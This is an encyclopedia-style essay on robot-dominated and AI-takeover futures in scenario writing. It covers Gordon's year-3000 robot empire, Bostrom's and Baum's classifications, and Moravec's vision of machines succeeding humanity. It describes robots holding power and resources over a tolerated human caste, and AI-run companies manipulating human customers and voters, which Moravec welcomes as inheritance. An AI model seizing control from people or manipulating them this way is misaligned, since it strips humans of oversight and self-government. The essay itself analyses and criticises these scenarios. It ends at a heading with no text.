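# Robot-dominated futures in long-range scenario writing

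## Long-range scenarios and what they are for

A long-range scenario is an account of how the world might develop over decades, centuries or millennia. Military planners, companies, governments and research groups use such scenarios to think about conditions for which nobody has data. A recurring idea in them is a civilisation run by machines instead of people. *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012), by the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, tells six stories about the next thousand years, one of them about the rise and fall of a robot empire. Philosophers, novelists and analysts of catastrophic risk have described similar futures for different purposes, and a reader who mistakes one kind of text for another will judge it by the wrong standard.

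### Four kinds of writing about the future

The writer of a *scenario* describes a course of events to explore a possibility, and claims only that things could go this way. A scenario is wrong if one of its steps could not occur or if the people in it act as no real people would, but not simply because the year arrives and the events haven't happened. The Millennium Project made "no pretense" of coming close to what will actually happen by the year 3000. It wanted to draw attention to present-day factors that could affect humanity's long-term survival.

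A *forecast* makes a stronger claim, that something will happen or will happen with a certain probability. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) quotes an early example from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that someone would more probably than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but one miss doesn't refute a claim of better-than-even odds. Forecasters who give probabilities show their skill over many forecasts, when the things they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

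*Fiction* does not commit its writer to a literally plausible account of the future. Bostrom separates futures offered for their symbolic or entertainment value from speculation meant to be judged on its literal plausibility. A novel about robot emperors can be badly written, but it can't be wrong about the year 3000. Readers make a mistake when they treat it as evidence of what will happen.

In a *risk analysis*, the analyst chooses a harm and assesses how it could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The analyst can overlook a way the harm could happen or misjudge one of the steps leading to it. If the harm is human extinction, nobody would be left to check the estimate afterwards, so it can be judged only by the reasoning behind it. Bostrom collects several estimates of this sort. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries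 at 30%, based partly on the "Doomsday argument", a controversial piece of probabilistic reasoning. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom himself had argued that it would be misguided to put the risk of "existential disaster", with no time limit, below 25%. He concedes that people who think the danger is severe may also be the most likely to write books about it.

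### From war planning to company strategy

Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, made scenarios a planning tool in the 1950s. The scenario consultant Stephen Millett writes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009) that Kahn convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently by laying out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Kahn defined a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged" (Hudson Institute, *The Use of Scenarios*).

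Kahn listed seven uses for scenarios. Among other things, they widen the range of possibilities an analyst considers, force the analyst to work through details that are easy to skip in an abstract discussion, and show military, economic and psychological factors interacting at once. Perhaps their most relevant use here is as artificial case histories, which partly substitute for real examples where those are scarce. This field has no real examples, because nobody has observed machines running a civilisation.

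Critics told Kahn that scenarios could be misleadingly far from reality. He replied that scenarios are not meant to predict, and that such criticism should be aimed at particular scenarios rather than the method. He still thought that a scenario should start from a reasonable version of the present and that its characters should behave as decision-makers plausibly would. But he warned against considering only the most probable course, because much of real history would have looked implausible in advance.

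Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, took the method into business and changed it. Millett points out that for Kahn a scenario was a path from the present, while for Wilson and Wack it was an alternative end state, whatever steps led there. Usage has never quite settled. Hughes, reviewing the typologies, finds that in most of them a scenario is still a succession of events through time, and *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another scholar's verdict of "methodological chaos". The older sense is the useful one for machine rule, because two writers can both picture robots in charge in 3000 and still disagree about the important steps that led there.

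Planners also fell out over whether to attach probabilities. Wack refused, because numbers would make his stories look like the forecasts he was trying to wean managers off. Millett takes the other side. In his experience of more than a hundred scenario projects, teams drift towards the futures they find interesting or flattering, and having to state a probability brings their hidden assumptions into the open. (He had helped to develop software for exactly this purpose, so he was hardly neutral.)

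That software is based on cross-impact analysis. Analysts choose up to 24 trends or issues, give each two to four possible outcomes, and assign every outcome a starting probability. Experts then judge how far each outcome would make the others more or less likely, and an algorithm adjusts the probabilities and groups the outcomes that tend to occur together. The quality of the results therefore depends on the quality of those judgments. Theodore Gordon, later the principal author of the robot empire scenario, devised cross-impact analysis with a fellow RAND researcher.

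### Exploratory and normative scenarios

An *exploratory* scenario starts from the present and extends tendencies that seem important. A *normative* scenario starts from a future that people would want to reach or avoid and traces a sequence of events that could lead to it. Kahn, who called the exploratory approach "extrapolative", compared the two in Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*. He thought they might produce the same results if carried through with full rigour, but analysts almost never do this, so the choice of approach affects the answer.

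A scenario writer can start from the spread of automation and follow it to machine rule, or start from a world under machine control and look for the steps that would produce it. Kahn allowed some implausible steps in the second, normative kind of scenario because its aim is to focus attention on an unlikely but very important event. That is reasonable for a warning, but it means that being able to describe a complete chain of events leading to machine rule is not evidence that the chain is likely.

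The Millennium Project normally looks 25 years ahead in exploratory work and 50 in normative work. A thousand years is a different exercise.

### The Delphi method

When data are lacking, researchers often consult experts, and the *Delphi method* is a procedure for doing so. Olaf Helmer, a colleague of Kahn's, played a central part in developing it at RAND. A coordinator sends a questionnaire to a panel, whose members answer separately. The coordinator then removes the names from the replies and sends everyone a summary, often with the reasons behind the unusual answers. Members can compare their views with the rest and revise them in the next round. Anonymity makes it easier for members to change their minds and harder for the most eminent person to sway the group.

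The Millennium Project used a two-round variant for its year-3000 study. Panel members described how various factors might develop over 100, 500 and 1,000 years. Gordon and his co-author Jerome Glenn used the answers to write draft scenarios, and the panel then commented on the drafts.

Agreement in a Delphi study may reflect the panel's knowledge, but it may equally reflect shared training and blind spots. Kahn's distinction between two kinds of uncertainty helps interpret such agreement. People betting on fair dice or a horse race can work out or intuit sensible odds, but people facing unknown territory may not know how many dice there are, which horses are running or even what counts as winning. Kahn thought a subjective probability in the second case can be largely meaningless except as a description of the person who holds it.

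Bostrom is less pessimistic about predicting the distant future. It may be easier, he suggests, to say where a traveller will be five hours into her journey than where she will be after one. He conjectures that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, this supports claims about what machines will eventually be able to do, but it doesn't settle who will control them. Bostrom himself says that having a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or at all.

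### Robots, software and machine rule

A *robot* is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence. *Artificial intelligence* (AI) is the ability of computer systems to do tasks that take intelligence when people do them, and the term also refers to the systems themselves. Robots and AI don't always go together, since a factory robot may have very little intelligence and an AI system may have no body. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including, in Bostrom's account, strategy and technological invention.

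*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes superintelligent AI from "superpowerful" AI, which has a much greater capacity to change the world than humans have. A brilliant system with no access to anything would be superintelligent but not superpowerful.

*Machine rule* is a condition in which AI systems or robots, not people, make the decisions that steer civilisation. The term applies however the condition began, and whether people are miserable, comfortable or dead. It can begin with an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems take decisive power from people against their wishes.

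A robot empire is easy to imagine because it resembles a human one, with an army, a territory and rulers whom people could in principle find and fight. Each new robot takes metal, motors and factory time to build, whereas software can be copied. Bostrom considers minds made by scanning a human brain in enough detail to reproduce it on a computer, and estimates that copying one might take minutes or hours. The supply of computing power would limit the number of copies. Such a mind could run with or without a robot body.

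A takeover by software might therefore involve no robots at the start. The systems could gain control of money, communications or weapons while still depending on people to staff the power stations and repair the hardware. A self-supporting robot economy wouldn't have that weakness. But software could be harder to destroy than a robot garrison, because people may never be sure they have deleted the last copy.

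### Machine rule among the long-run courses of civilisation

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. One is *extinction*, in which humans either die out and leave no meaningful replacement or continuation, or change so much that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*.

In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation falls, rebuilds and falls again. Bostrom doubts this could last. Suppose each cycle has at least a probability *p* of ending the pattern, through either extinction or a move to a far more advanced condition. The chance that the pattern continues through *n* cycles is then at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, this limit is about 12% after twenty cycles and keeps falling towards zero. The pattern can last for ever only if the chance of it ending falls fast enough from one cycle to the next.

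In a *plateau*, technology levels off not radically above its current level and stays there. Bostrom finds this unlikely too, because a decision to stop would have to hold permanently in every country.

The last scenario is *posthumanity*, for which he sets deliberately rough thresholds. A population above a trillion would qualify, as would a life expectancy above 500 years or a large share of minds well beyond the present human maximum, so posthumanity does not require anyone's body to change.

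Baum and colleagues classify civilisation's possible futures differently, using four types of trajectory. A *status quo* trajectory keeps civilisation broadly as it is. A *catastrophe* trajectory brings severe harm, from which survivors may or may not recover. A *technological transformation* trajectory puts civilisation on a fundamentally different course, and an *astronomical* trajectory takes it beyond Earth. They look ahead a million, a billion or a trillion years, and acknowledge that one scenario can belong to several classes.

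In one possible scenario, no people are left by the year 3000, and robots descended from human designs run a large and inventive civilisation on Earth. By Bostrom's criterion this is extinction, because the human species has ended. Whether it is also posthumanity depends on whether humanity turned into the robots or died out and left them behind, and he offers no test for telling these apart. Baum and colleagues, however, define "human civilization" as any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, and they expressly include one led by engineered, non-biological beings. By their definition, civilisation has continued and the robot world is a technological transformation. They also mention, as a controversial possibility, that technology might replace humanity with "something superior" and so greatly increase the value of what exists on Earth.

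Their own scheme is not entirely consistent here. They also list human extinction among the catastrophes, with population, production and quality of life all falling to zero, but they allow in a note that production might continue if automated technology could run without human upkeep.

The choice of category affects the numbers people quote. Leslie's 30% concerns humanity's failure to survive. Bostrom's 25% concerns existential disaster, which he defines as the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. A flourishing robot civilisation without people would presumably count towards Leslie's figure, but towards Bostrom's only if one judged that what the robots did with the future had little value.

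If people survive under machine rule, neither scheme shows that machines are in control. Bostrom charts the level of technology, and Baum and colleagues chart some overall measure of civilisation, which may drop below zero if, for instance, autonomous machines gain control and make lives worse than unconsciousness. Robots could govern for a century and then lose control to people again without changing either line.

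## The year-3000 study and its robot empire

As the year 2000 approached, people looked back over the past thousand years far more than they looked ahead to the next thousand. To fill that gap, the Millennium Project ran a study in 1999 and 2000 with the Foundation for the Future, which had been holding seminars under the title Humanity 3000. The study's stories can fairly be judged on whether they were based on what the panel said and whether their steps follow from one another, but not as forecasts, since the organisers made "no pretense" of prediction.

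### From questionnaire to story

The panel began with people from the foundation's seminars. The Millennium Project added others recommended by its regional branches and other research institutes, or found by searching the literature and the internet. The questionnaire asked for each member's profession, and the choices included science fiction, art and military affairs as well as natural science and engineering. Many members already had an interest in the distant future, and the ratings suggest they were willing to consider radical technology. On average, they thought it more than "almost certain" that nanotechnology, which means building things by placing individual atoms and molecules, would affect human life in the year 3000.

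The first questionnaire was due in September 1999 and listed 19 factors, from abrupt climate change to conversation with other species. The organisers took these from statements by the seminar participants and from the Millennium Project's earlier work. Members gave each factor three scores, then described where it was heading and what might change its course. They also suggested benchmarks for the next 100, 500 and 1,000 years and added any important consequences they thought were unlikely. In the instructions, the organisers recommended a sentence or two per question and asked members to "have pity on the study team". The replies came to about a hundred pages.

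In the answers on nanotechnology, for example, one member expected it to be at least as common as electricity within a hundred years. Another, writing as if from 500 years ahead, described people altering their bodies so freely that "only religious fanatics are unaltered humans". For the thousand-year mark, someone wrote that humans had reached the limits of the technology.

Glenn and Gordon divided the six scenarios between them, and each was the principal author of three. They chose subjects that seemed to touch on most of the factors the panel considered crucial. Gordon and Glenn (2000) report in *Millennium 3000 Scenarios* that they asked the panel to comment on the drafts and to suggest one or two fundamental questions that each story raised. They published the drafts in the journal *Futures* to attract more criticism, and then rewrote them.

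Gordon reused some of the panel's sentences almost unchanged in the robot scenario, but he sometimes changed their meaning. In an answer about nanotechnology, one member described a human family that spreads and diversifies until resources run short, after which natural selection favours whoever exploits them best. Gordon kept the argument and much of the wording but made robots the winners. The panel supplied many of the scenario's elements, but the plot is Gordon's, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the panel's finding.

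The panel's comments quote lines from the draft, so readers can also see what changed in the rewrite. The draft described the machines as "self replicating and therefore evolving". A panel member objected that an exact copy is by definition the same as the original, while evolution requires change, and Gordon removed the "therefore". Another member wanted the museums in the story to record the glory of human history as well as its folly, and Gordon made that change. He also dropped a passage about manipulating atomic nuclei after members attacked its physics. The panel had more serious objections to the structure of the plot, but Gordon mostly kept that structure.

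Some of those consulted doubted that the exercise was worthwhile. One commentator expected machines to reach human intelligence within a few decades and then go far beyond it, and compared the panel's task to blue-green algae predicting the future of apes. Another put the margin of error at 100% by the year 2100. Defenders replied that early futurists were better at anticipating what would happen than how or when, and that those details matter less over a thousand years. They also pointed to Francis Bacon, whose list of future inventions in *New Atlantis* had held up fairly well after some four centuries. But Bacon is one success picked out afterwards, and success in predicting inventions is weak evidence that anyone can predict who will govern, which is mostly what the robot empire scenario is about.

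### What the ratings measured

Each of the three scores ran from 1 to 5. The first was for how plausible it was that the factor would influence the human condition in a thousand years. The second was for how important its effect would be if it did occur, and the third for how far policy or funding could change its course. The Millennium Project averaged the scores and multiplied the three averages together to get an index. For human-environment dynamics, which covers population, resources and their effects on each other, the sum is:

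4.114 × 4.163 × 4.095 ≈ 70.1

That was the highest index of the 19. The index can range from 1 to 125, and a factor with a middling 3 on every scale would get 27. Five of the results relate to the robot empire or give context for it.

| Factor | Plausibility | Importance | Scope for intervention | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-environment dynamics | 4.114 | 4.163 | 4.095 | 70.1 |
| Nanotechnology | 4.311 | 3.814 | 3.930 | 64.6 |
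| Forms of governance | 3.091 | 4.429 | 4.000 | 54.8 |
| Control of forces that could destroy humanity | 2.891 | 4.341 | 3.788 | 47.5 |
| Conscious technology | 3.545 | 3.548 | 3.738 | 47.0 |

(The published table calls the governance factor "Forms of Movement". The questionnaire shows that this is a mistake.)

The index is useful for deciding what to write about, but it doesn't measure danger. A plausibility score of 4 doesn't mean twice the probability of a score of 2, and multiplying the scores doesn't produce probabilities. The wording of a factor can also distort its rank. Members rated control over the forces that could destroy humanity second in importance, behind governance, but gave it a low score for plausibility. Because they were judging whether humanity would gain that control, a pessimist who expected it never to do so would naturally give a low score. The factor's eighth-place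 rank is therefore not evidence that the danger is small.

Conscious technology came just behind, but the gap is too small to matter, since a rise of about 0.04 in one of its three averages would close it. The questionnaire defined the term as AI, nanotechnology, genetic engineering and several other fields combining to produce "technologically augmented human beings". This factor is therefore about people with machines added to them, and another factor, increasing intelligence, is also about people. None of the 19 factors was about AI by itself or about machines taking power, so no score in the study, including the 47.0, is a rating of machine takeover.

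Some members raised the possibility anyway. Under conscious technology, one warned that "the computer mind" might begin to control human beings and perhaps eliminate them. Under nanotechnology, another imagined a new self-conscious species that wonders what humans are for, keeps them in a zoo until it can find out, and brings its offspring to see them on Sundays. Both were answering the question about important low-probability consequences, so they presumably thought such outcomes unlikely. They didn't say how unlikely, and the other members weren't asked.

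### The rise and fall of the robots

Gordon's narrator tells the story as history from the year 3000. The robots are made possible by nanotechnology and by AI, which advances after an international project maps the neurons and synapses of the brain. The demand comes from jobs that are dull, dangerous or repetitive. Early robots work on production lines, and later ones sweep mines, defuse bombs, clean sewers, deliver goods, till fields and dig for resources deep in the earth. The smallest enter human bodies to help surgeons. Others spy for the police and for criminals. People in the twenty-first century love these machines.

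By 2200 the robots have long been repairing and copying themselves. Rensselaer Polytechnic, an American engineering university, tries to catalogue them and counts 100,675,000 machines of 575,567 different kinds. That is about one robot for every sixty people alive in 2000, a small number for machines that will later rule. The machines have begun to evolve, and they get better at their jobs faster than even directed human evolution would allow. They understand ordinary language and can reason about situations that their designers didn't expect. Their makers also give them emotions. At first the robots generally follow a set of Laws of Robotics, initially enforced by custom and later by legislation. The phrase comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which the laws forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. The laws eventually lapse in Gordon's scenario, but he never explains how.

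In 2235 most of the machines join common communications networks and run common programs, which each adapts for itself, so "what one knew, all knew." Owners like the change because it makes their robots smarter immediately and costs little, and nobody in the story treats it as a transfer of power.

The robots then move into work that people might have expected to keep. They become teachers, artists, philosophers and politicians, and "shepherds of the less adept humans". They set out for other stars on journeys of 10,000 years. People still have leisure, learning and the enjoyment of life, although the robots learn faster and seem to be enjoying themselves too. Humans have become a caste that the robots tolerate and somewhat pity. Many turn to genetic engineering to keep up, and cults, crazes and addictions spread quickly among the rest. The Earth may be getting harder for people to live on,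 but this doesn't trouble the robots, who get most of the scarce resources because they use them more efficiently.

From about 2500, in what the narrator calls "the time of the second crusade", people begin to talk of slavery and to ask whether God intended this. "Cyber commandos" under "hereditary general-priests" study the relationships among the machines, looking for mechanical and emotional weaknesses. They devise a plan to take away the robots' ability to replicate, which takes three generations to carry out. (One commentator on the study counted forty generations to a millennium, which would make this about 75 years.) They rely on ingenuity, randomness, secrecy, dedication and distraction. The robot population stops growing, politics shifts "subtly", and leadership passes back to people. The narrator promised a "machine-war" at the start, but he describes no battle and doesn't explain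 how the commandos stopped the robots from replicating.

The people who win are very different from those who lost. By 3000 nearly everyone is a cyborg, a human with manufactured parts, and genetic engineering has made the natural human body hard to define. A minority called the "Hu-Manish", after the Amish, have refused all these changes. A few pure robots survive under human control. Each enhanced person can command about 10¹² watts, which Gordon estimates is enough to levitate the Great Pyramid. A panel member estimated that all of humanity used about 10¹³ watts at the time of the study, as much as ten of these cyborgs could command.

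In the middle of the story, robots rule, holding "positions of power" and acting as shepherds to the people. People wanted the robots, paid for them and welcomed the network, so this rule doesn't begin with an AI takeover. People object about 265 years after the network was switched on.

### The case for the scenario

The best part of Gordon's story is the robots' rise, which passes Kahn's test because the decision-makers behave as real ones plausibly would. Factories and armies want robots to do work that people dislike or die doing, and owners want a cheap improvement to machines they already have. No one, including the robots, has to want robots in charge. Machines rebel in the most familiar stories of this kind, but here people rebel after robots have been running things for a long time.

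That makes the early steps hard to dismiss. Anyone who wanted to stop the process in 2235 would have had to persuade millions of owners to refuse an upgrade that worked, to prevent a harm that nobody had yet suffered, and it isn't clear who would have listened. One panel member saw a similar idea in the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that people would drift into such dependence on machines that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, even though people had not deliberately handed over power and the machines had not deliberately seized it.

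Gordon also gives a specific reason for the robots' dominance. They hold power because they can make more of themselves, and they lose it when they can't. A critic can therefore question whether self-replication would really keep such machines in charge and whether losing it would bring them down. Stories in which the machines are simply too clever to resist contain no such specific claim to examine.

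At the end of Gordon's story, machine rule gives way to human leadership, but the old world doesn't return. Some people call the change a regression, while others insist that human destiny should stay with biology. The descendants of this second group still fill themselves with machinery.

None of this makes the revolt convincing. Until about 2500, Gordon explains why people act and traces the consequences. After that, he states that a plan succeeded without explaining how, as a historian of a real revolution would be expected to do.

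### What the plot takes for granted

Gordon states some of his assumptions openly and leaves others for the reader to find. The plot needs at least these eleven.

1. Machines come to do nearly everything better than people, including work that depends on judgement, such as politics and teaching.

2. Robots can build working copies of themselves. They must also be self-sufficient, able to supply their own materials, energy and spare parts without human labour. Gordon implies this when he has them mining, repairing and claiming scarce resources, but he never describes who runs the power stations.

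3. Machines that copy themselves also improve. For this the copies have to vary, and something other than a human owner has to select which variants survive.

4. Robots with shared knowledge act as one group. Two robots could know all the same facts and still want different things, but in the story no robots fight each other and none take the people's side.

5. The robots are attached to their position but not ruthless about it. They keep power and resources for centuries, yet they tolerate the people below them, and the narrator mentions no reprisals when those people turn against them.

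6. People let authority go without much of a struggle. Neither governments nor the Laws of Robotics prevent it.

7. Everything happens slowly. The network comes more than two centuries after the first crude robots, and the revolt more than two and a half centuries after the network. People stay numerous and organised throughout.

8. Machines outrun people until the revolt is over. If people had improved themselves at the same speed, there would have been no separate caste of rulers to overthrow. Gordon weakens this himself by remarking that biomedical engineering made keeping up "easier than it might have been".

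9. A conspiracy can remain secret for three generations from networked machines that are cleverer than the conspirators. Earlier in the same story, ultra-small robots work as spies.

10. Ending self-replication is enough to end robot rule. The robots can't get round it by building new machines in ordinary factories, by moving their minds into other hardware as software, or by finding people willing to help them.

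11. The victory lasts. If the plan took 75 years and began in 2500, people then have to go more than four centuries without anyone building another population of self-copying robots, although the cyborgs inherit all the technology to do it.

The scenario probably depends most on the robots' restraint. Slightly more ruthless robots would not have let the general-priests live long enough for their office to become hereditary, while robots that cared a little less about their own position might have yielded to a polite request.

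### What the panel thought

The Millennium Project printed comments from the second round but not votes, and members could skip any scenario, so nobody can work out what share of the panel approved of the robot empire. The comments, all of which concern the draft, show a range of opinion.

Several members praised the six scenarios overall. One called them "a mind-expanding set of scenarios", and another had enjoyed them like a good novel. A third compared them to fiction too, but complained of "technobabble and lurid conflict" better suited to dark military science fiction than to sober assessment. Members also wanted to see the grounds for each story, and one group asked for branching paths instead of a single line of events. That last criticism applies directly to the robot empire scenario, because Gordon never stops at a turning point, such as the decision to connect the machines, to show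 what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

A larger group of critics thought the scenarios relied too heavily on technology. One said that in every scenario inventions were virtually the only cause of historical change, and society merely reacted. Others found religion, ethics, population or the politics of power missing. One asked whether all the authors were American and whether any were women; the two principal authors, Glenn and Gordon, are both men. The criticism about technology applies slightly less to the robot empire, because a religious movement brings the robots down. But Gordon gives the movement only a few sentences, and he doesn't explain how priests came to hold military rank or to pass it on to their children.

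Readers' opinions of the robot empire itself ranged from broad acceptance to contempt. The friendliest would "buy" most of it but found the counter-revolution a little far-fetched and thought people and machines were more likely to merge. Another wrote that it began reasonably and then drifted into "science fantasy". A third found it an interesting part of some bigger scheme, but not a logical whole. The harshest compared it to the synopsis of a science fiction story with "a classic idiot plot", one that works only if the characters ignore every clue. This reader gave up when the general-priests appeared. They judged the scenario highly improbable, mainly because biological technology would develop alongside robotics and narrow the gap between people and machines.

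The friendliest and the harshest reader both expected people to change along with their machines. If they are right, the two sides in Gordon's story never separate enough to have a war. In his draft, human enhancement was "still a game of catch-up". The published version makes some allowance for their point by making it easier to catch up, but the rest of the plot still depends on a gap between people and machines. Members also asked where the machines' goals would come from, why the network should take until 2235, and whether cleverer robots would fall for the commandos' plan.

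Five panel members wrote extra scenarios. In one, Rosaleen Love imagined robots at world trade talks in Seattle in 2050. Robots in the form of sea turtles, which monitor the health of tropical oceans, demonstrate outside the meeting. Robot police guard it, and robot economists negotiate inside. Each kind of robot has learned different things from its job and so sees the world differently. The police have amended Asimov's first law so that it forbids injury to robots as well as people. Love's piece is whimsical and covers far less than a thousand years, but it usefully corrects Gordon because its robots are intelligent, have minds of their own, and take opposite sides in a street protest.

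The study's list of questions from the review includes whether AI will free people to evolve their minds "or enslave or eliminate us". No factor in the first questionnaire had directly addressed this. Writing the stories and arguing about them raised the question, which is roughly what Kahn had hoped scenarios would do.

### The Millennium Project since then

The computer scientist Ray Kurzweil praised the scenarios when Gordon and Glenn republished them in 2002, but he thought the changes would come much earlier. The Millennium Project's own later work also uses earlier dates. Its *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) contains three stories about employment and automation. In the first, "It's Complicated—A Mixed Bag", AGI arrives in the 2030s. By the middle of that decade it can learn almost anything much faster than people, and training programmes can't keep up.

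Most of the workforce still has work in the 2050 scenario. Of six billion workers, two billion have employers, two billion work for themselves, one billion are in the informal economy and one billion are unemployed or between occupations. Labour unions and some technology entrepreneurs have pushed for machines that help workers instead of replacing them. Automation is also limited by demand, because unemployed people with little income can't buy much of what the machines produce. Gordon's robots don't face this limit because nobody in their empire has to sell anything.

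In this Millennium Project scenario, more than a billion collaborative robots, which work alongside people, are in use by 2050. That is about ten times the whole robot population that Gordon's cataloguers counted for 2200, but no robots are in power. The US Supreme Court has ruled that an AI mature enough to demand rights automatically gets them, and such an AI then pays tax on its income. Many people fear that a superintelligence will become a superior "species", and many are trying to join human minds and bodies to AI so that the two can evolve together. In 2000, some of Gordon's critics had expected that kind of merging, which Gordon's characters reach only after their war with the robots.

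Opposition also comes much sooner in this scenario than in Gordon's, where people wait until about 2500. Before 2050 there are worldwide protests against AI, violent neo-Luddites and communities that live off the grid. Governments argue over whether to regulate the new technologies more aggressively, and compromise on an online system that gives everyone current information and projections about science and technology. In 2025 and 2026, the Millennium Project's work included the governance of AGI.

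## Machines as humanity's successors

In Gordon's story people win back the leadership of civilisation, but other writers of the period expected machines to take it over permanently. One panel member told the Millennium Project about a Stanford University seminar titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity By 2100?", prompted by new books from Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been predicting such a replacement since the 1980s and welcomed it.

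### Moravec's four generations

Moravec started from the embarrassing fact that by the early 1970s computers could solve calculus problems about as well as a college freshman, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. His own 1979 robot needed five hours to travel 90 feet, he told Charles Platt in *Superhumanism* (1995), an interview for *Wired*. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, whereas people have been reasoning abstractly for perhaps 100,000 years and aren't very good at it. He thought robot builders should follow the course of animal evolution and add abilities a few at a time.

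He also estimated how much computing power a mind needs. After comparing the circuits of the human retina with computer vision programs, he judged that a machine would need a billion computations a second to match the retina, about what an average supercomputer could do in 1993. Scaling up to the whole brain gave ten trillion. Computers had been getting a thousand times faster every twenty years, so a ten-thousandfold gain would take:

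20 × log(10,000) ÷ log(1,000) ≈ 27 years

On that trend, a supercomputer would match the brain around 2020. An equally powerful computer small and cheap enough to fit inside a robot would take longer, and Moravec's timetable runs to 2040.

| Generation | Years | Instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1 billion | Reptile | Finds its way around and handles everyday objects |
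| Second | 2010–2020 | 30 billion | Mammal | Learns from its own successes and failures |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 trillion | Primate | Models the world and rehearses tasks in simulation |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3 trillion | Human | Reasons about its model and understands language |

Suppose a robot can't finish a job in someone's kitchen because the worktop is too small. A first-generation robot keeps failing until its owner moves things or finds new software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and then probably finds its own way to do the job. A third-generation robot practises in simulation beforehand and usually succeeds the first time. If someone mentions that the bath is running, a fourth-generation robot works out that the bath will overflow and goes to turn off the tap. It can also act on a request such as "make a smarter robot", and from then on robots design their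 own successors.

Moravec soon pushed back his dates. By 1995 he expected the first generation of robots around 2010. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted human-level machines by 2040, but in his article *Rise of the Robots*, from the same year, he raised the requirement to 100 trillion instructions a second and expected robots to only begin rivaling people by 2050. He conceded there that robotics had "failed rather completely" to live up to earlier predictions. His early dates were wrong, since nobody could buy a general-purpose household robot in 2010. An error of a few decades matters less over a thousand years, provided that progress has only been slower than he thought and doesn't stop.

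### A retirement that begins at birth

Once robots do all the productive work, people could still earn money by entertaining one another, but their customers would need money too. At present, people with jobs in farming and manufacturing spend their wages on services, but the robots that replaced them would not. Money would pile up in the robot industries until, at the extreme, the warehouses were full of goods that nobody could afford. In the Millennium Project's 2050 scenario, a shortage of customers limits automation. Moravec relies on taxation to address the problem.

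Shareholders would keep collecting dividends, but Moravec doubts that a voting majority without shares would tolerate a small class of idle owners. Voters would tax the robot companies to fund a pension, then keep lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". He doesn't expect people to mind the idleness. Hunter-gatherers in a good spot could collect several days' food in an afternoon, and he thinks this tribal past prepared people well for being rich with nothing to do.

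The companies eventually have no human staff. Robots can't vote, and Moravec has few qualms about that because a builder can make a robot that enjoys serving. Legislators write the law into the companies' motives, in an elaborate version of Asimov's laws, so that the companies have no desire to cheat. "Police" clauses make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue, and antitrust clauses break up any company that grows too large.

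Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to repair the failures of the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought designing the machines and the laws controlling them would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

He describes another weakness in the plan without seeming troubled by it. Companies competing for customers will build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and use them to steer people, "like adults redirecting toddlers". But the customers are also the voters who set the taxes and write the laws, and companies could presumably steer them towards a tax cut as well as a product. People would then hold the highest authority on Earth but exercise little of it. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of his later book, describes people as owning the companies only nominally, and perhaps living like pets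 or animals in a nature preserve.

### Superintelligent wildlife

High taxes and safety rules on Earth push the companies' larger research projects into space. A company sends a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where robots use local materials and sunlight to build a facility of almost any size. If the parent company goes bankrupt, its research division has nobody to obey. Moravec told Platt that the result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

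In Moravec's scenario, people on Earth may improve their bodies and minds within broad human limits, but anyone who wants to go further must give up legal standing as a human being, along with their pension, their vote and the right to live on the planet. Those who do receive enough money to set up a home in space. Moravec calls these former people, along with former companies, "Exes". They rewrite themselves as they like, trade designs and swap whole personalities, until nobody can easily tell which of them began as people.

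He expects the Exes to compete hard but seldom fight, because they can foresee the losses from a conflict and will usually prefer a compromise or a merger. In an extract from the interview in Elon University's database of predictions, he adds that "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Reputation also helps keep order, since an Ex could remember billions of others, while a person can maintain relationships with only about two hundred. A cheat would therefore soon run out of partners.

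This is a reasonable argument for peace between rough equals that can trade and retaliate, but it gives little reason to think the weak would be safe. Moravec says that an Ex that falls behind its neighbours will probably be eaten, with its materials and useful thoughts put to someone else's purposes, and that this may be the routine fate of people who leave Earth too late. Only a planetary defence run by the law-abiding companies protects those who stay. But he expects machines to develop faster in space than in Earth's tame economy, so the defenders would steadily fall behind the machines they were defending against.

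A revolt like Gordon's could not undo this, because even defeating every machine on Earth would leave the Exes untouched. Moravec doesn't think anyone should want to undo it. In *Mind Children* (1988) he argues that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture is now stored largely outside the body, in libraries and computers. People still have to maintain it. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next without human help, and DNA, as Moravec puts it, "will find itself out of a job". He calls the machines humanity's "artificial progeny" because they will inherit its culture, as well as being built by people.

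### Warwick's warning

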